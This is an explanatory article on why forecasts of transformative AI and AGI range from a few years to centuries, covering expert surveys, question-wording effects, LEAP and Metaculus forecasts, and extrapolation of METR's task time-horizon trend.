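# Why forecasts of transformative AI range from a few years to centuries, and how to reconcile them

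## The range of forecasts and how to read them

Forecasts of transformative AI, often called "AI timelines", estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some very advanced stage. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, which are changes to society or the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Most forecasters instead predict when AI will reach a certain level of skill, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Exact definitions vary.

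Forecast dates differ by more than a century. The AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress, expects AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human occupation by 2116. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave 2200 as his date for human-level AI in Martin Ford's book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018).

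The forecasters disagree about the world, but they are also giving different kinds of numbers about different events. It helps to sort out these differences before taking sides.

### What a single year leaves out

A forecast that comes as one year is a summary of something longer, a set of probabilities spread over many years. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives these chances that AGI will exist:

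| By the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 85% |

This forecaster's median is 2045, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The remaining 15% is the tail, which covers dates after 2100 and the chance that AGI never arrives. The forecaster might split it into 10% for "late" and 5% for "never". The forecast has no average date because "never" has no year, which is one good reason to report medians.

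The likeliest time is about a decade before the median, because the chance grows fastest between 2030 and 2035, by three percentage points a year. This difference matters for the best-known short forecast, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. As Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the scenario followed the likeliest course of events, and its authors' medians were later.

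Some forecasts also give a date that assumes the event will happen. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, skilled forecasters and the public. In spring 2026 its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80%. The experts put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, or about 60% overall, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s, seven or eight years after the conditional one. These estimates are rough because both inputs are medians of many people's answers.

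Survey dates also depend on how researchers process the answers. Grace and colleagues collected three points from each respondent, each a year paired with a probability, fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to them, and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent a chance that the event never happens. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so for them everything after about 2073 comes from the shape of the curve. It is therefore safer to read 2116 as "very late" than as a specific date.

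### Capability, adoption and effect

A forecaster may be predicting when some laboratory can build a system that does the work (capability), when most firms will use it (adoption), or when growth, employment or daily life will look different as a result (effect). Grace and colleagues asked only about capability and told their respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The gaps between the stages can be long. Brooks illustrates this with self-driving cars in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026). He heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and rode in a forerunner of Google's Waymo taxis in 2012. By 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Brooks reckons that software typically needs 20 years or more to spread, and that technologies that reshaped the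 world's economy took over 50 years of deployment at scale. These figures are rules of thumb, since he bases them on chosen examples and not on a count.

Recent AI shows the same gap over a much shorter period. By September 2026, AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, more than three years sooner than Todd had forecast a year earlier. Yet Todd cites a figure of only 5.7% for the share of work tasks for which workers were using AI at the end of 2025, and large effects on GDP and employment had not appeared. People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same year, depending on whether they look at mathematics or GDP, without being wrong about the facts.

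The stages need not come in order, though. LEAP's experts also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second is based on medians, but it suggests that some of these experts expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of AGI.

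### Who makes the forecasts

The heads of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. In October 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse reported in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was confident of very powerful capabilities within two to three years, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in three to five. Executives see systems before they are released, but 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, observes in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* that they also have products to sell and funds to raise.

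AI researchers in general have less of that incentive and understand the technology, but publishing papers on one type of algorithm doesn't teach them to forecast. Their 2023 answers are already dated. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a later round, from December 2024, and its full title includes the words "sooner than we thought".

Independent modellers derive dates from explicit assumptions about factors such as computing power and research effort. The AI Futures Project uses two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists when a company would rather keep only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

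Economists more often forecast output and employment, which come at the end of the chain from capability to effect. LEAP's experts include economists as well as AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers.

Superforecasters are generalists who have been unusually accurate on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. Members of the public in LEAP tend to expect slower progress. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

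Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. Barnett (2020) wrote its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and in early December 2026 the combined estimate of about 1,900 forecasters was 15 April 2030. 80,000 Hours considers the question's definition of general AI too strict because its four conditions include robotic skills, but also too lax because it does not require long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight.

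The median Metaculus forecast has varied widely. In 2020 it was 50 years away. A later snapshot of about 1,500 forecasters had a median of April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late 2026, another quarter after April 2038, and 1.7% beyond 2199. By about October 2025 the median had moved to October 2033, and it has since returned to almost exactly its earlier date. A less demanding companion question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), stood at October 2027 in about October 2025, six years earlier than the main question.

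These groups overlap and read one another's work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is also a leader of Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters, and Metaculus lists the project's November post among the key factors for its AGI question. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### The forecasts side by side

Entries marked "history" date from before 2026. They record what people once expected, and some of the same people would answer differently now.

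| Group and source | Made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent modellers (Lifland and colleagues) | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Independent modellers (Lifland and colleagues) | Nov 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Company leaders: Amodei (Hastings-Woodhouse) | By Oct 2025 (history) | "Very powerful capabilities" | Within 2–3 years |
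| Company leaders: Hassabis (Hastings-Woodhouse) | By Oct 2025 (history) | AGI | In 3–5 years |
| Open crowd (Metaculus) | Dec 2026 | First general AI system, robotics included | Median April 2030 |
| Public (Forecasting Research Institute) | Apr–May 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Median 2037 |
| Experts, LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | Apr–May 2026 | Impact on the level of agriculture or greater | 35% by 2040 |
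| Superforecasters, LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Experts, LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 (history) | High-level machine intelligence: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
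| Superforecasters (80,000 Hours) | 2022 (history) | AGI, Metaculus definition | 25% by about 2048 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 (history) | Full automation of labor: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2022 (history) | Full automation of labor | 50% by 2164 |
| Individual: Brooks (Packt) | 2018 (history) | AGI or human-level AI | 50% by 2200 |

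Nearly all of these people were forecasting when AI would be capable of something, rather than when it would be adopted. If they all followed the instructions, slow adoption cannot explain a gap between 2030 and 2116. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents instead had adoption in mind when they answered about occupations.

Brooks gave the date 2200 when Ford asked his interviewees for the year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Five declined and 18 answered, most of them anonymously. Only two went on the record: Brooks, who gave the latest date, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave the earliest, 2029. In Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and said he thought machines would be about as smart as a mouse by 2029. The following year, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, he wrote that he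 wished he had said 2300 and that he was using that year in his talks. He put the average of the 18 guesses at around 2099 and acknowledged that his own might have skewed it a little. Without his guess the average would still be about 2093, so he was not alone in 2018 in expecting AGI to take many decades.

In 2019, Brooks argued that AGI must be further off than widespread driverless cars, because a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to drive. He cited Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years. The argument only works if AGI includes driving, and LEAP's definition excludes physical work. The premise about driverless cars has also become harder to judge. Waymo now carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), counts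 three separate crews of people who help the cars, and does not accept that this is what the industry promised.

That post also reviews dated predictions that Brooks first published on 1 January 2018, before Ford's book appeared. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog would come no earlier than 2048, and that one that understands humans as a six-year-old does would come "not in my lifetime", which Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, defines as not before 2050. In 2026 he left both predictions open and their dates unchanged. These dates are lower bounds, and a lower bound of 2050 is compatible with a median of 2060 or 2300. The predictions are therefore consistent with the 2200 that he gave Ford, but they don't show whether he would still give that date.

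What remains, once medians, floors and conditional dates are sorted out, comes mostly from these disagreements:

- Forecasters disagree over what has to happen. In a single survey the median moved from 2047 to 2116 when the wording changed from "tasks" to "occupations".
- Some extend the steep trends of the last few years, and others start from how long technologies have usually taken.
- Some expect AI that does AI research to speed up its own improvement. Others expect the work to stall for want of chips, data or experiments.
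- An AI that excels at software and mathematics, where success is easy to check, may or may not soon manage the messier remainder of human work.
- Even with such an AI in hand, firms and institutions might reorganise around it within a few years or take half a century.

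## How the wording of the question moves the date

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts and its academic partners asked AI researchers when machines would outdo people at everything. Each respondent got one of two versions of the question at random, either about every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) or about every occupation (full automation of labor).

The surveys also test the effect of wording, because each respondent was randomly given one of two versions of the question. The two groups should hold the same views on average, so a large difference between their answers has to come from the questions.

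*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In 2022 the team sent the survey to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences. In 2023 they expanded it to six venues and paid respondents $50. The extra venues made little difference. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts from researchers at the old and new venues differed by about three months for HLMI and six years for full automation.

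| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies (share of those contacted) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers on full automation | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| Full automation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

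The low response rates matter less for the gap between the two wordings than for the dates. In 2023, researchers in industry and highly cited researchers replied less often than others, which may have shifted the dates, but they were equally underrepresented among respondents to both versions of the question.

Similar researchers would probably give earlier dates today than the 2023 ones, judging by the December 2024 round. A 2019 follow-up survey doesn't belong in the series because its designers changed the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts notes in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

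### Two dates for one event

A machine that can do every task in a surgeon's job, better and for less money, can do the surgeon's job, and the same goes for every other occupation. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by someone who worked at AI Impacts during the two later surveys, the surveys' lead author, Katja Grace, meant "task" to include whole occupations, each counting as one complicated task. On that reading, HLMI is the harder milestone because it includes every occupation and everything else people do. Full automation should therefore come before HLMI or at the same time.

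So a forecaster should think full automation at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. The researchers' answers break this rule badly. They gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but Adamczewski's recalculation of the same data puts full automation at only 20% by 2051.

The gap appears in the unprocessed answers, which Adamczewski also published, so curve-fitting didn't cause it. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation.

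However, the processing does affect how to read 2116. Adamczewski plotted the chances that individual respondents gave full automation by 2080 and by 2100, and found one cluster near zero and another near 100%. Averaging the two clusters can put the 50% point in a year that hardly anyone in either would have picked. The full automation date also moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by the following survey, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then 13.

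### What the respondents may have pictured

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap. Their paper and the essay discuss several possible explanations, some more plausible than others.

Only the HLMI version told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Someone who expects a war or a pandemic to halt research could therefore give full automation a lower chance. But the disaster would have to be very likely to explain the gap. Suppose researchers give HLMI a 50% chance by about 2050 in an undisturbed world, and full automation a 20% chance in the real one. Since 40% of 50% is 20%, they can give an undisturbed world at most a 40% chance. They must then see at least a 60% chance of a disaster that stops science. The essay's author doubts that they do, and also doubts that most respondents read the instructions closely enough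 for the difference to matter.

Grace and colleagues suspected, from their experience testing the questions, that some respondents had adoption in mind. They said so in the preprint of the 2023 paper but not in the journal version. "Full automation of labor" does sound like a state of the economy. If they are right, these respondents imagined more than half a century in which machines could do anyone's job better and for less, yet employers went on hiring people. That isn't absurd, given Brooks's rule of thumb that economy-wide deployment takes over 50 years. But the explanation requires a great many respondents to have disregarded the instruction to ignore adoption.

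The preprint also suggests that respondents may have included physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Some of their other answers are evidence against this. In 2016 they expected machines to match surgeons decades before AI researchers, who work at a desk. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had studied in Europe expected machines to match surgeons in 46 years and AI researchers in 80. The figures were 41 and 124 for North Americans, and 31 and 109 for Asians.

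The 2023 survey also asked respondents to name an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). AI researchers may overrate their own line of work, but these answers suggest that they did not see manual work as the main obstacle. Physical work could still explain part of the gap, because only four of the survey's 39 specific tasks needed a robot body (folding laundry, assembling LEGO, wiring a house and running a race), and each respondent saw just four of the 39.

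That last detail points to the explanation the essay's author favours, that "every task" and "every occupation" bring different examples to mind. Before the HLMI question, respondents typically gave dates for a few narrow, well-specified tasks, such as writing a high-school history essay. Before the question on full automation, they gave dates for four whole jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then tried to think of the job that would be automated last. Each group may have treated its examples as typical of all tasks or all occupations.

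The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2042 as the 50% date for a machine that could take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run the study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Yet they put the full automation of AI researchers later than any of the 39 tasks. The hardest of those tasks was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which they expected by 2050. So these respondents thought the job involved something beyond producing good papers, perhaps choosing the questions or running a team.

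The essay proposes a partial test using the survey data but doesn't carry it out. Respondents saw different tasks, so if those who happened to get hard ones also gave later dates for HLMI, the examples affected how they understood "every task". A future survey could also ask the same people both questions.

The later date, 2116, may still be closer to what respondents think about AGI. They may have taken "every task" to mean a long list of narrow assignments, which would make 2047 a forecast of something less than AGI. The essay rounds 2116 to "maybe never" and leaves open whether the median researcher expects AGI in the foreseeable future.

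Another 2023 result supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. Grace and colleagues extended each estimate in a straight line, and the median area reached human level in 19 years, or 2042. Allowing for acceleration should make the date earlier, since 60% of respondents said progress was faster in the second half of their time in the field. However, areas such as speech recognition are narrow, so this estimate may omit the same hard-to-specify parts of human work as the HLMI answers do.

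### Asking for a year or for a probability

All the timing questions also came in two formats, again assigned at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they say how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure was 40 years, a mistake in the first survey that the team kept for consistency.) Both formats yield points on the same curve of probability over time, so a consistent forecaster would give the same forecast in either.

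Researchers predicted later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when asked how likely it was by a given year than when asked in which year it would reach a given probability. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2057 (34 years away) for the first question and 2040 (17 years away) for the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern.

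Adamczewski shows how odd this effect is with a question about automating retail sales. Among respondents asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Among those asked for the chance by 2043, half said 50% or less. Perhaps people asked for a date assume that automation will happen, while people asked for a probability consider that it might not. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which format is more accurate.

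The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the gap between some groups of respondents. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. But in 2016 the gap between Asians and North Americans was 44 years, so who answers can also matter a great deal.

### The LEAP question

LEAP's AGI question, from April and May 2026, has a much tighter definition. The system must be commercially available, and running it can cost at most five times as much as the human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

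This milestone is in most respects easier than HLMI. It leaves out physical work and a tenth of the tasks in each job, and it doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people. The comparison is slightly less clear because a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the results describes AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

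The question also has an unusual resolution rule, under which panel members forecast whether, and when, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist. This gives a vague event a definite test, but it makes the date depend partly on the psychology of the judges. The panel might take years to recognise a system that already qualifies, or it might accept an impressive one too soon. Anyone who gives a date in the 2060s is also predicting the judgement of a panel that will by then have largely new members.

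The forecast comes in two steps: the chance that the panel will agree before 2100, which the median expert put at 80%, and then dates on the assumption that it does. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives the overall ones:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the year in which the right-hand column reaches 50%. The overall chance is 0.8 times the conditional chance, so the conditional chance in that year must be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so the overall median is roughly 2057, seven years after the conditional median.

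The difference grows quickly as confidence falls. With the same conditional dates, an expert who was 95% sure of AGI this century would have an overall median of about 2052. At 70%, the median would be about 2063, and below 50% there would be no median before 2100.

For the group, 2057 is only approximate, because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. Take three imaginary experts:

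| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Expert B | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Expert C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, the same as in the LEAP calculation, but the median of the experts' overall chances is 27%. The gap comes from expert C, who thinks that AGI will come soon or not at all. If the experts who doubt AGI also expect it late, multiplying the medians can give too low a figure instead. We would need the individual answers to tell which case is closer to the truth.

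LEAP's first release, in 2025, shows how easily a question about a panel's verdict can mislead. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Experts were asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Their average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, but the release presented these figures as the chances the average expert gave each scenario.

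Those answers are forecasts of vote shares. A pollster who expects a party to win 45% of the vote may give it only a 10% chance of winning the election. Similarly, an expert who is nearly sure of moderate progress may still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Readers therefore can't calculate each scenario's probability from the vote shares. A vote for the rapid scenario would also mean only that it fits better than the other two, so much of what it describes might not have happened.

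The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the mistake. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to judge the world to be closest to the rapid scenario. The 2026 question on AGI doesn't have this problem, because respondents were asked directly for the probability that a majority will agree. The 80% is therefore a probability, though it is about the panel's opinion.

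### How much of the late end survives

By a rough calculation, wording can account for four-fifths of the gap between the early and late forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for HLMI among the volunteers who made predictions in the project's 2025 forecasting survey. The 2023 researchers' date is 2116 when the question is about occupations, but 2047 when it is about tasks. Switching to tasks therefore removes 69 of the 86 years between 2030 and 2116.

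That assumes the task version captures what the researchers believe. Adamczewski prefers to treat the two versions as equally good attempts at one question. When he pools the answers with equal weight, the 50% date is 2073, and the change removes 43 of the 86 years, or half. A fair range for this pair of forecasts is therefore half to four-fifths. The passage of time explains some of the remainder, because the researchers answered in 2023.

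Most people who quote a date from the 2023 survey give the one for tasks rather than the one for occupations, perhaps without noticing the difference. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

With the wording fixed, late dates remain mainly in the tails of the forecasts. Even for HLMI, the version with the earlier dates, the 2023 forecast doesn't reach 80% until 2110. LEAP's experts put about 40% on dates after 2065 or never, including about 20% on dates after 2100 or never. Some individuals are much more sceptical. In Adamczewski's pooled results, a quarter of the researchers gave automation of all tasks or occupations a chance of 25% or less by 2103. They expect a date in the next century however the question is phrased.

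Wording explains much less of the gap between 2030 and the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project's survey defined HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Like LEAP, it left out physical work, and its standard was if anything higher. Its volunteers still gave a date about 27 years earlier than the one implied by LEAP's experts. The 2023 researchers' date for HLMI was also about ten years earlier than LEAP's, even though their definition includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. If definitions explained these differences, the easier milestone would have the earlier date. LEAP's rule about the panel's agreement may make its date a few years later, but most of the difference must come from what respondents believe about AI and how fast it will improve.

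## Extrapolating recent trends and reasoning from long-run base rates

Two forecasters can agree on what AGI means and still predict dates a century apart, because they look at different parts of the past. One extrapolates a measure of AI's abilities that has been rising quickly, which tends to give a date within years. The other notes that researchers have been trying to build AGI for 70 years without success, and asks how much longer such an effort is likely to take. This gives a median wait of decades, with a real chance of centuries.

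### The time horizon

Forecasters who extend a trend mostly use one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure and applied it to two existing collections of software and machine-learning tasks, plus 66 new short tasks. They timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve relating its success rate to how long the tasks take people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because models do better on shorter tasks.

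A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks like METR's that take a skilled person five hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

The horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on which years one fits. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) estimated a long-run figure of 196 days using a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland cut their assumed current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest figure, 3.6 months, from METR's November update. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold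 in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

These doubling times are more robust than the horizons. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as its exact length, although some people fail and some tasks have only an estimated time. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of 31 long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries these uncertainties through the whole calculation. It finds that a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that scales all task times equally raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only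 about five months.

If METR's stronger human testers tended to get the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would really be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks, as METR acknowledges, and it can differ greatly between fields. GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open mathematics problem that would have taken an expert an estimated one to three months, far longer than the horizons METR was reporting for software.

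### Why the trend is getting harder to measure

In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because METR had estimated the new Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. But the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a spread of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The interval was wide because the model succeeded at so much of the test that few tasks remained to show where its limit lay.

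Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate. Having two specialists each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of work and can easily cost more than a million dollars. For month-long tasks, it would take about 16,700 hours.

In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its suite. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. However, most of the human completion times behind the new results are estimates.

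The open-ended tasks gave weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are signs of progress at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". But METR has too few open-ended tasks to predict how quickly models will improve at them. The well-measured trend therefore covers mostly work that a computer can check, which is also the work that AI companies can most easily train models to do.

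### From a horizon to a date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting point, a doubling time and a target. In May 2026 the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. If the target is a working month of 167 hours, the horizon has to double log₂(167 / 3.1) = 5.75 times. That takes 23 months if it doubles every four months and 40 months if it doubles every seven, so the horizon would reach a working month in April 2028 or September 2029.

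Newer starting points move these dates a long way in both directions. METR measures some models late and skips others (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*), so other people estimate the missing figures. One way is to convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a time horizon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September using this method. Naam, an author and investor, doesn't believe AI can achieve this on real work, and contrasts the figure with data that OpenAI and Google have published on tasks inside the companies. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon on those tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

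| Starting point, at 80% success | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 26.7 hours, September 2026 (reconstructed) | 2.64 | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| 12 minutes, autumn 2026 (work inside OpenAI) | 9.7 | About the start of 2030 | Mid-2032 |

The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high. To reach it from 3.1 hours, the horizon would have had to double three times in four months, whereas on METR's trend it would have doubled about once. The horizon of one working week that METR reported in November is a better guide to the newest models, though it presumably refers to 50% success, METR's usual standard. Going from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes just over two doublings. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a model would complete month-long tasks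 half the time by about July 2027.

The 12 minutes is hard to interpret for a different reason. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. It is odd that a model should complete nearly half of tasks that long but fall below 80% on anything over 12 minutes, unless many of its failures have little to do with length. Some tasks are vague or impossible. If a fifth of them fail for such reasons, no model can have an 80% horizon of any length, however capable it is. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections readers raised, along with doubts about the index and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data, is far ahead.

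Still, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is evidence from actual work, and Faisal reports that OpenAI concedes its models do worse on employees' requests than on METR's original tasks. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but if the horizon on real work doubled only once a year, the last row of the table would end in 2036.

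### What horizon would be enough, and whether the line bends

A one-month horizon is an arbitrary target. The AI Futures Project looked for the horizon that would correspond to an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo first guessed that this would take an 80% horizon of three years, then lowered his guess to one year because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. Moving the target from a month to a year adds 3.6 doublings, which take 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 25 months if it doubles every seven. Moving it from one year to three adds another 1.6 doublings. Because the horizon grows exponentially, even large disagreements about the target shift the date by only a year or two, provided the trend continues.

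By August the project had stopped relying on the horizon alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other trends, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. They came to prefer the speed-up because it is closer to what they want to predict. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, based on new estimates of how much AI is accelerating research.

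They also note strong disagreement about whether the horizon's growth rate is increasing. There is a good argument that it must increase at some point. A competent person can keep working on a project indefinitely by planning, noticing mistakes and starting again, so an AI with the same skills would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches.

Small changes in the doubling time can greatly alter the forecast. Suppose the first doubling after May 2026 takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches one year after 57 months, in early 2031, compared with 37 months if the doubling time stays constant. These three curves are hard to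 tell apart with a few years of noisy data.

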